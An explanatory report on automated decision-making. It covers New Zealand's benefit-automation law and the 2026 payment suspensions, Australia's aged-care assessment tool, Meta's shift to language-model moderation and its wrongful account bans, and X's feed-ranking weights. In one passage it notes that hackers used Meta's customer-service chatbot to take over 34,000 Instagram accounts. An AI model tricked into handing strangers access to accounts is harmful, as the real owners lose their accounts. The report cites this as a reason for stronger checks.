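New Zealand has given its benefits agency, the Ministry of Social Development, a permanent power to hand decisions to software, one far more general than Togo and South Africa used in an emergency. MPs took the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill from its first reading to its last on 29 May 2026, under a fast procedure called urgency. *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, an article by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, notes that there were no select committee hearings or public submissions. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records royal assent on 4 June, so the bill is now an Act.

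### A general power to automate

In 2024, officials told their minister that 33 processes already used automated decision-making, according to papers the Ministry of Social Development (2025) later released. The officials asked for clear legal authority to reduce the legal risk.

Outsiders could learn little about these processes. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) said in reply to an information request that its website listed only two automated processes in October 2025. One renews Jobseeker Support, the unemployment benefit, when people reapply after 26 weeks, provided they meet all the criteria and nothing looks wrong. The other uses tax department data to make decisions about child support that the government passes on to parents receiving benefits.

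1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the new Act lets the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under provisions specified in the law. The government describes its plans more narrowly. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, says computers will make only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. *Modernising our processes*, a page from Work and Income, the ministry's service for claimants, adds that the systems follow set criteria and are not generative AI.

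These are promises about how the ministry will use the power. The bill's disclosure statement, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), describes the power without either limit. The ministry's internal rules, *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, also go further than the minister. They cover machine learning, and they allow staff to automate a discretionary decision once they have identified the legal risks and reduced, removed or accepted them.

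The Privacy Commissioner remained concerned about the general power, and a committee that advises on drafting laws also raised its risks. The ministry replied that stronger safeguards made up for the power's breadth. In 2024 its officials had considered listing every automated process in legislation, but decided updating the list would become too burdensome as automation grew. The ministry can therefore automate further decisions without Parliament voting on each one.

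### Who checks the ministry

In 2023, Parliament set conditions for automating child support decisions. The system had to be reasonably reliable and under the ministry's control, and a person had to be available to decide instead. Staff could replace an automated decision only if the new one was better for the claimant. Claimants had the same rights of review and appeal as if a person had made the decision. The 2026 Act expands the legal safeguards by specifying what the Standard must take into account and requiring the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commissioner about it.

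The ministry also revised the Standard in 2026. The Privacy Commissioner (2025) had recommended reviewing it before an earlier bill expanded automation. The old version required only that the review of a challenged decision not be automated. The new version requires that human reviewers have the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the automated step. This is a real improvement because, if software stops a payment when no form arrives, a reviewer can ask whether the letter went to an old address instead of only confirming that the form is missing.

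But the ministry mostly checks its own compliance. The manager responsible for a process can accept the remaining risk of bias, and the chief executive can approve exceptions to the whole Standard. Officials rejected external compliance reviews in 2024 as too expensive for one agency. In October 2025 the ministry could not say how many people had complained about automated decisions, because it does not sort complaints by topic.

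The ministry had also consulted few people about the new law. It did not consult Māori on the specific proposals, although they are overrepresented among benefit recipients. Its own quality panel said that an April 2026 addition to the bill's regulatory impact statement only partially met the required standard because consultation was limited.

### Payments that continue and payments that stop

Automation in New Zealand's annual benefit reviews can both spare people paperwork and cut off their money. A separate law passed in 2025 introduced these reviews, and the new Act extends them to ten more types of assistance, including childcare subsidies. The table combines information from Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances* with the detailed design in the Ministry of Social Development's *Mandatory Reviews*.

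| What the claimant does | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms online that nothing has changed | The payment usually continues at the same rate | Software |
| Reports a change | Staff work out what it means for the payment | A person |
| Returns a paper form | Staff process it by hand | A person |
| Asks for more time before the due date | Staff may grant up to 20 working days or an exemption | A person |
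| Does not reply | The payment stops on the due date | Software |

If software wrongly continues a payment, the ministry loses money and the claimant may later owe a debt. Wrongly stopping a payment may leave the claimant unable to pay this week's rent.

The new Act requires staff to step in mainly where the ministry might overpay. They must consider asking for more information before continuing a payment if someone either has declared no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years, or receives only supplementary help and declares no income. The Act does not require a person to look at the case before software suspends a payment for lack of a reply.

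Software similarly removes a child from a caregiver's benefit when the child turns 18, unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still financially dependent and in education. The ministry writes to the caregiver 25 working days before the birthday. If a girl turns 18 in March and stays at school until December, her mother is still entitled to include her for those nine months, but could lose the money in March if the mother misses the letter. Previously, caregivers did not have to contact the ministry to confirm that an 18-year-old was still dependent.

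This change is the only part of the Act expected to save money, about NZ$20.5 million over five years. Much of that may come, as the law intends, from teenagers who have left school. But the published total does not separate those savings from payments that entitled families lose by not replying.

### Whether automation caused the 2026 suspensions

In September 2026 the Ministry of Social Development apologised for wrongly suspending payments during the annual reviews. Its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two separate failures. Both arose from the 2025 law on reviews, and the reviews began in March 2026, so the new Act did not cause either failure.

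The first affected the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills and which pensioners normally get without applying. The 2025 law should have kept these payments going when pensioners missed a review of some other payment, but the ministry left out the necessary clause and wrongly suspended the winter payments of 16,270 pensioners and veterans. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon blamed an IT issue, while Upston blamed an omission in the policy and the law, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment due to*. The ministry's review supports Upston's explanation. The software correctly applied a badly written law, so better software would not have prevented the suspensions.

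People noticed the problem early. The Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports that an employee raised it on 30 April and that other staff and claimants kept reporting it for three months. They were told that the system was working as the law intended. The ministry treated their reports as individual concerns, and senior leaders did not hear about them until 13 August. An agency that cannot count complaints about automation is likely to miss patterns like this one.

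The second failure was a backlog. The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change, but around 80% did, and more people than expected used paper forms. The ministry suspended the main benefits of 2,460 people and the supplementary payments of 11,990 because it had not processed their replies in time. That is roughly one suspension for every ten reviews done by September. Some people got their payments back before the next one was due. Others had to wait, and the average arrears were NZ$390 for main benefits and NZ$140 for supplementary payments.

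Automation played a larger part here. Payments stop automatically on the due date, and the detailed design has no outcome for a form that has been returned but not read. The software most likely stopped these payments because no one had recorded the review as complete. In its summary, the ministry blames its workload forecast, but a backlog of unread forms does not stop payments by itself. Automatic emails warning of suspension then led more people to contact an already overloaded ministry, and a fault in another email system left some people unaware that they had a letter waiting online.

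The ministry could have kept paying anyone who had replied until an official read their form. It would have overpaid some people for a few weeks, and might have had to recover the money later. Under the system it chose, claimants went without their benefits because of the ministry's delay, even when they had done everything right. The ministry has since paid the arrears, but it says the law does not allow it to pay compensation.

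In the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts mean* (2026), union leader Fleur Fitzsimons argues that automation with less human oversight could cause errors on a larger scale. She describes the failed reviews as work "processed by real people", which is only partly right, since software probably stopped the payments. Her point about staffing is stronger, because the ministry wants automation to free up staff, but this process created more work than they could keep up with.

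### Can a computer exercise a discretion?

A rule tells the decision-maker what to do once the facts are known, while a discretion leaves a choice that requires judgement. Software can count 20 working days, but it takes judgement to decide whether a death in the family is a good enough reason for a late medical certificate. New Zealand leaves decisions about extra time to staff.

Courts have doubted whether a computer's output counts as a decision without a law that makes it one. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to excuse a taxpayer from interest if he paid a lump sum. The Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter was not a binding decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, so the taxpayer could not rely on it even though he had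 paid the lump sum.

Explicit authority for automated decisions, as in New Zealand's Act, resolves much of this doubt, but it does not give the software judgement. Under administrative law, officials with discretion should generally consider each case individually instead of applying a policy mechanically. A fixed rule cannot do that, and a trained model can only compare the case with past ones. A law that lets software exercise discretion may therefore make the software's decisions valid without giving claimants the individual consideration that the discretion was meant to provide.

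Parliament can avoid the problem by replacing the discretion with a rule. The New Zealand Government's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* did this in 2025. Officials could previously choose whether to check that someone still qualified, and the new law made a check compulsory at least every 52 weeks. Rules like this are predictable, and people can read them in advance. But a strict rule needs exceptions for every situation its drafters can foresee, and they can miss one, as happened with the winter payments.

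The Greens mainly object to this loss of judgement. In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, Menéndez March (2026) argues that a computer cannot see a person's circumstances or weigh the consequences of refusing help. He also cites Robodebt. The government answers that automating simple decisions will give case managers more time with claimants, and that people can still challenge the result.

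Each side is right about some decisions. Renewing a benefit for someone whose situation has not changed needs little judgement, and making that person wait for an official helps nobody. Refusing an emergency payment because a family's problem does not fit the form is the sort of mistake Menéndez March fears. The Robodebt comparison is weaker, because New Zealand asks people about their actual circumstances and does not invent an income for them, although in both systems failing to reply counts against the claimant.

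### Australian assessors who could not change the result

A process can involve people throughout and still leave the decision to software, as with Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool. Assessors collect information about an older person who needs care and enter it into the tool, which sets the funding class that determines how much help the person can get. Assessors could not override the result, even if they thought it was plainly wrong for that person.

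An assessor in this position can influence the result only through the answers. Suppose a man can dress himself, but it takes him an hour and leaves him too tired to cook. If the form asks only whether he can dress without help, the true answer is yes. An assessor who could override the result could add the missing fact and raise his class. An assessor who can't override it can either record the misleading answer or enter a false one to get the right result, but false answers would corrupt the data later used to check the tool.

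People made 834 requests for internal review. Like the number of reversed moderation decisions in Europe, that number is not an error rate. A review helps only if the reviewer can depart from the tool, because running the same answers through the same rules will produce the same class. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation, and a bill in the Senate proposed to restore assessors' professional judgement.

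New Zealand's approach is almost the reverse. Many of its automated decisions involve no official, but someone who challenges one should reach a person with the power to change it. That is probably better for a simple renewal. But care needs are hard to describe on a form, and an assessor who has seen the person at home is well placed to notice a mistake. The assessor should be able to correct it before the person goes without care.

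A 2026 bill has extended the argument about discretion to Australia's disability insurance scheme. The disputed term is "evaluative determinations", and Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, has objected to the proposal. Evaluating what support a disabled person needs normally involves judgement. Two people with the same diagnosis may need very different help if one lives with a healthy partner and the other lives alone.

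The Australian government also plans a federal framework for automated decisions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended. Permitting the use of computers would not be enough, because Australian social security law already let the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions before Robodebt began, and that did not make income averaging lawful. The framework would help claimants more if it required a person with the power to change the result to look at a case before a payment stops, and kept payments going when the agency is late.

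## Post removals and account bans at Meta

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, where it removes posts and bans accounts that break its Community Standards. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that the company has long used AI to detect spam and abuse, and has paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts. In 2026, Meta began replacing many of those reviewers with large language models. Meta writes the standards, enforces them and decides most appeals, so its users depend heavily on how well the company checks its software.

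### From a post to a strike

Suppose a reporter receives a death threat and posts a screenshot of it on Instagram as news. Meta's software checks the post, and anyone who sees it can report it. If the software rates it as highly likely to break a rule, it can remove the post at once. Less certain cases have traditionally gone to human reviewers, including thousands of contractors around the world, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. TechRound reports that by 2025, Meta was also using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models rated them as highly unlikely to break a rule.

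If Meta removes the screenshot, it tells the reporter which rule she broke and may add a strike to her account. She can appeal unless there are "extreme safety concerns", according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and Meta restores posts it decides it should not have removed.

Meta's older tools are trained classifiers. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, they have sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language. A classifier trained on examples of threats would probably give the screenshot a high score because the words in it are a threat. A language model can read the reporter's caption together with Meta's written policy, so it is more likely to recognize that she is reporting the threat, not making it.

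Meta uses language models alongside its older classifiers, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which relays Guardian interviews with Meta employees. Thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the combined system classifies and ranks posts, and one employee said this made it very hard to find out why the system had made some decisions. Even a helpful employee may therefore be unable to give users a useful explanation of why their posts were removed.

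Meta trained its language models on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. A model trained this way can make fewer mistakes than the reviewers if their mistakes are random. For example, if one reviewer in five hastily removes screenshots like the reporter's, the model can learn from the other four. But if four in five remove them because they misunderstand the exception for news, the model will learn to remove them too. Appeal decisions are better training data because people have reviewed the case twice, but they cover only users who appealed. As reviewers leave, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to teach its models about new slang or new kinds of abuse.

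### From strikes to a ban

Strikes work a little like penalty points on a driving licence. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, describes the system in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). A first strike usually brings only a warning, later ones bring restrictions, and each strike expires after a year. Meta disables accounts that reach a set number of strikes, with separate limits for ordinary and severe strikes.

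Meta can also disable an account for a single severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or making a credible threat to kill someone. The Board calls this "one and done". Wrongly disabling an account this way harms the user much more than a mistaken strike, because the user loses the whole account without getting the usual warnings first.

Instagram has few penalties between removing a post and banning an account. Meta can suspend Facebook accounts for increasing periods, but it told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts and instead stops them from broadcasting live. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so many users face no penalty beyond post removal until they lose their account. SMEX, a digital rights group, points out that Meta's public rules don't mention this difference between Facebook and Instagram.

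Meta's public rules also contradict each other. One page says a user may be unable to post for 30 days after five strikes, while another lists the same penalty only after ten.

### What Meta promised in March 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems would suit repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing their tactics.

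In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently done better than its existing systems in all of its tests. Meta would compare each model with its most experienced reviewers before letting the model make real decisions, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. People would still write the policies, evaluate the models, report cases to law enforcement and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

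The announcement itself makes a weaker promise, that people will "continue to play a key role" in those appeals. An employee who spends ten seconds approving a model's recommendation would arguably satisfy either promise. A banned user needs someone who reads the appeal and has enough time and authority to disagree with the model.

### What the test figures compare

Meta supports the change with results from its own internal tests. Nobody outside the company has verified them.

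| Meta's claim | What it compares | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation, with a rate of mistakes over 60% lower | AI and Meta's review teams | What the rate is a share of |
| AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day | AI and review teams, which had caught none of these | The total number of attempts, and any false alarms |
| User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | Reports before and after the change | How many fan or parody accounts the system removed |
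| AI made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations, on average | AI and human reviewers | The number of decisions, the languages, and what counts as a mistake |

The first row doesn't give the denominator for the rate of mistakes, which affects how many wrong removals remain. Suppose Meta's reviewers removed 100 posts for sexual solicitation, 90 correctly and 10 by mistake, and the AI correctly removes 180 from the same set of posts. If the rate is the share of removals that are wrong, cutting it by 60% takes it from 10% to 4%, which leaves seven or eight wrong removals, about a quarter fewer than before. If it is the share of harmless posts that get removed, wrong removals fall from ten to four.

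The 13% figure, which came later and covers more kinds of decision, is much less impressive than the early result for solicitation. It is also an average, so the AI could still do worse than people on some policies or in some languages. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether the models met Meta's condition of doing better in all of its tests.

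An AI that makes fewer mistakes per decision than people do can still make more mistakes in total if it reviews more posts. If people review a million posts and get 50,000 wrong, an AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes would get 43,500 wrong. If Meta has the AI review two million posts because it is cheaper, it would get 87,000 wrong. The AI's total passes the human total once it reviews about 15% more posts than people did, although it would also catch more real violations.

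### How many posts Meta wrongly removes

Meta publishes regular transparency reports. It counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. That is about 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

Meta prefers to point out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure isn't very informative, because the total includes hundreds of billions of posts and comments, nearly all of them things like holiday photos that no moderator would consider removing. The share of removals that were correct is more useful. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that this was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to one in ten removals on Facebook and up to about one in eight on Instagram were mistakes.

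The headline figure can also hide large changes. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its rate of mistakes had remained consistent in the fourth quarter of 2025, except that false positives had risen by over 100%. Doubling the previous quarter's 52.7 million wrong removals would give about 105 million, still only about 0.05% of 200 billion posts.

Meta measures the accuracy of its decisions by having people label a sample of them. It says two people may review the same sample, with a third to settle disagreements. This is a sensible method, but Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are on its platforms. If the model that measures violations misses the same kinds as the model that removes them, the statistics will leave those violations out.

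Removing fewer posts is another way to make fewer mistakes. In December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that "too often, harmless content gets taken down" (quoted in Daily Voice's *Moderation Mess*). Meta then concentrated its automatic searches on the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. TechRound reports that bullying posts on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of the content people viewed. A platform that raises its threshold for removal usually takes down fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. Meta claims that language models can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is possible because they are a different detector, not just the old one with a new threshold.

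### Half of the human reviews

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, citing four people familiar with the matter (cited in 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026). Meta planned to replace more of these requests by the end of the year, and might cut human review of some types of content by more than 90%. People still usually handled appeals. These percentages are shares of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, not of all moderation decisions.

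Later summaries disagree about when AI replaced half of the human reviews at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, but 凤凰网科技 and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* both say "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is almost certainly right. Meta was still describing early tests of the AI systems in March 2026, which would be strange if they had taken over half of the reviews the year before.

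Meta told the public in March to expect a careful change over several years, but three months later it had reportedly replaced half of the reviews. The Financial Times' sources said the change could save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that saving money was the purpose and pointed to its test results.

Employees told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta was moving too fast and had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta disputes. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Results from one model don't automatically carry over to another, and Meta's public statements about the 13% don't name the model it tested.

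By late November the employees' complaints had become more serious. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what they told the Guardian. Some moderation teams had lost half their staff, and one employee had tried to contact several teams only to learn that they no longer existed. The AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that its latest tests showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, the same figures it had given in June. There seems to be no public figure for how much human review was left by then.

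These employees spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the system. Some had also just watched colleagues lose their jobs. But both they and Meta could be right, because the employees describe individual failures and slow repairs, which an average error rate would not show.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board normally rules on individual posts. On 4 June 2026 it published its first decision on a permanent ban, in a case that Meta had referred to it. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

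Meta did not review either post promptly. The journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and they got colleagues to review the account. In the first review, Meta removed a different post, which used a sexual slur against her. It identified the two threats only in the second review, and then banned the account. By then she had reported the threats to the police herself.

The Board agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts that Meta had referred. But it was seriously concerned that the journalist had needed personal contacts to get help, and noted that anyone without them would have had no recourse. It also thought the delay had been unfair to the man who ran the account, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction had only stopped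 him from broadcasting live. The Board suggested that Meta could instead make an account read-only temporarily, so that the user keeps the account but can't post.

Meta told the Board that it judges severe cases individually, considering factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", so that it can respond quickly to dangerous accounts. The Board found these factors too vague because two reviewers with the same information could reach different decisions.

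When the Board asked for comments, SMEX (2026) complained that it could not assess whether the ban was justified without knowing what the posts contained. The Board later said it had left out some details to protect the journalist.

More than 750 comments met the Board's terms anyway, and most were about other people's bans. Users said they had lost accounts without an explanation they could understand, and that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Many said the company had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some had paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises round-the-clock support, and still couldn't get useful help.

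The Board did not investigate these complaints individually, and its rules don't let it hear them as appeals. The complaints show that many people feel wronged, but not how many of the bans were mistakes, since some commenters may have broken the rules. Still, automatic detection can be expected to produce wrongful accusations of child exploitation because offenders are so rare, as in the earlier example of a platform with 3 billion accounts.

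The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. It said companies should publish how many strikes lead to a ban, tell users what part automation played, keep the reasons and the appeal form available after a ban, and let users explain in writing why the decision is wrong. It also pointed out that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". Australia's assessment tool for aged care had the same weakness.

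The Board's principle that companies should prioritise human review in "edge cases" may not go far enough. An innocent user whose family photo gets a very high score might not count as an edge case, and software could still reject the appeal.

The decision required little of Meta, which had already banned the account, and the Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Meta had answered all of the Board's questions. In March it promised that people would make the final decision on these appeals, which would meet one of the main complaints if Meta keeps its promise.

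### The wrongful bans

*Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes two of several bans that The New York Times investigated in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review.

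Athenia Rodney lost the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she had run for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times contacted the company.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, said the company's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the Times asked about. If so, these cases provide little evidence about whether language models ban people by mistake more often. The comments to the Oversight Board don't help answer that question either, because the Board stopped accepting them in early February, before the March announcement.

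Roberts' answer does not address the appeals, though. Whichever tool banned Rodney, nobody corrected the mistake when she sent proof of her identity. A better model for judging posts might not have helped her. If the hackers posted illegal material, the software may have judged the posts correctly and been wrong only about who was responsible. An employee could have established that from the login records and her documents.

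Meta also has an AI support assistant that can explain why a post was removed and show the options for appeal. In March, the company began letting it help some locked-out users log back in. Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. If an assistant can restore access to accounts, a thief can trick it into giving them someone else's, so account recovery needs stronger checks than most other customer service.

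Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, has recorded a sharp rise in cases. Infobae reports a total of 657 across all platforms in the first half of 2026, of which 514 involved Meta. Several outlets, including Arab48, attribute all 657 to Meta and compare them with 210 in the whole of 2025. Even 514 is more than twice the 2025 figure. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented response. The rise may be partly because more people have heard of the group and sent it their cases. Not every case was an error or a decision made by AI. Meta said, for example, that most of its account removals in Brazil, where supporters of President Lula lost accounts before the election, complied with court orders or electoral rules.

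### The case for automation

Meta removes too many posts and accounts to do without software. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), Meta took down more than 20 million posts in one quarter of 2025 under its policy on violent and graphic content alone. RMIT says Meta caught 97% of these before they reached users, but Meta's own measure counts posts found before anyone reported them, which some people may already have seen. In a report for the European Union's disinformation code, Meta (2026) says it acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. If a person spent one minute on each, Meta would need about 25,000 people working eight hours every day just to handle fake accounts.

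The same argument is much weaker for appeals. Most of those fake accounts presumably belong to spammers who will never appeal. Meta needs enough staff to handle the real people who do, and it doesn't publish enough about bans to show how many of them there are. The EU gives users further ways to challenge a decision, but users elsewhere mostly depend on Meta.

Another good reason to use the new models is that they cover more languages. Meta says that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. For a small language, the realistic alternative may be a handful of reviewers or none, so even a mediocre model could find threats that Meta would otherwise miss. But Meta's employees say that the models are weakest outside English. Before anyone has thoroughly tested a model in a language, it would be reasonable to let it find suspicious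 posts in that language, but not to let it ban people.

Automation also makes decisions more consistent. Two tired contractors may disagree about the reporter's screenshot, while a model with fixed settings will usually treat similar posts alike. Consistency helps users only if the decision is right. If the model misreads a slang word, it will misread it in every post, and the employees who spoke to the Guardian worried about how fast such mistakes could spread. Meta can also correct a repeated mistake for everyone at once, if it finds out about it. Working appeals are one of the best ways to find out, so Meta's models will probably improve more slowly if users can't reach anyone.

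The harm to moderators may be the strongest argument for automating removals. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* describes legal action by people who moderated Meta's platforms for contractors in Kenya. They said they developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after watching extremely violent material for as little as $1.50 an hour. These are the workers' own accounts and don't show how common such injuries are, but it is hard to believe anyone could watch that material all day without risk. If software can recognise a video of a killing that moderators have already seen many times, there is no good reason to make another person watch it.

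Some people will still have to look at such material, because Meta needs them to label examples, test its models and hear appeals from users accused of the worst offences. There should be far fewer of them, and the company could afford to give them better pay, shorter shifts and proper psychological care. The people who are replaced will be protected from the work, but they will also lose their jobs. One employee told the Guardian that Meta was cutting both the low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled complicated cases. Preventing trauma is a much weaker reason for cutting the full-time staff.

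## How social media feeds are ranked, and what users can choose

Meta removes a small share of the posts on its platforms, but ranking affects all of them because it determines which posts people see. Social media companies also delegate ranking more completely than any other decision. Software orders the feed whenever a user opens the app, no moderator checks the result, and users have nothing to appeal. People control ranking mainly in advance, by choosing what the software should optimize for. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (Çelebi, 2026).

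### From thousands of posts to 35

X's default feed is called For You. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code whose author used AI to trace it, describes roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts look promising given what the user has recently engaged with.
2. Filters drop unsuitable candidates, such as duplicates.
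3. A trained model makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. Most are probabilities that this user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it.
4. Software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
5. Further rules adjust the scores, and the system selects 50 posts.
6. Visibility rules remove some of the 50, and the user gets 35.

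The model in step 3 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. X (2026) says it adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. The model learns from users' behavior to make its predictions, but the weights in step 4 are numbers in a settings file. For You therefore combines a trained model with a fixed rule, and X uses the rule to set how much each prediction counts.

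### How a weight changes the order

The formula in step 4 is:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

Suppose the system compares two posts for one user. The first is a friend's holiday photo, which the user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The second is an angry claim about a politician, which the user has a 4% chance of liking and a 2% chance of replying to. A like has a weight of 0.5, and the example ignores all other actions.

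| Weight on replies | Holiday photo | Angry claim | Which comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.12 | The photo |
| 13.5 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 | 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.29 | The claim |

For the same user and the same posts, the order reverses when the weight on replies passes 8. The table compares the weight Twitter used in 2023, 13.5, with the weight in X's 2026 code, 5.

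Some weights are negative. The weight on reports is −234, so even a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user reports the angry claim would take 0.117 off its score of 0.12. The formula multiplies the weights by predictions about one user, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post already has. People online were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5, the weight on likes, and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

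### What X has published

Twitter first released its code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that the code lacked key parameters, but that an accompanying file valued a reply at 27 reposts and a like at half a repost. An update cut the value of a reply to 13.5 reposts, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* points out that Elon Musk promised to keep the published code current but did not. X published a new version in January 2026, which researchers called redacted. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

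A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in the updated 2023 formula and now has 10 times the weight. This doesn't prove that X cares less about arguments than before. The model behind the predictions has changed, and X gives rare actions larger weights partly because their probabilities are small. Copying a post's link, for example, has 40 times the weight of a like. X also raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 when an original post comes from someone the user follows who also follows them. If this applies to the friend with the holiday photo, the photo's score doubles to 0.30.

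Time spent looking at a post has a weight of 0.004 per second. If the model's predictions go into the formula as plain seconds, a predicted 20 seconds would add 0.08, as much as a 16% chance of a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out viewing time, because people stare at trashy posts they would never choose to share.

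The adjustments in step 5 also reflect choices by the company. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one person can't fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. Separate code can place a little-seen post from a small account around the middle of the feed. The system can also reorder posts for advertisers, so that advertisements appear only beside suitable posts, and one filter removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law.

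Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers could exploit them. X did start a pilot of a page where some users can check whether their posts or accounts carry labels that reduce their reach, which begins to address the problem of hidden demotions. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release. Outsiders can therefore check what the ranking rewards, but they need experiments to learn how it affects users.

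### What people click and what they say they want

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences, which means it treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Revealed preferences often differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. For example, a driver may slow down to look at a crash without wanting to see more crashes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The results are in standard deviations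 (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary, and 0.2 SD is usually considered small.

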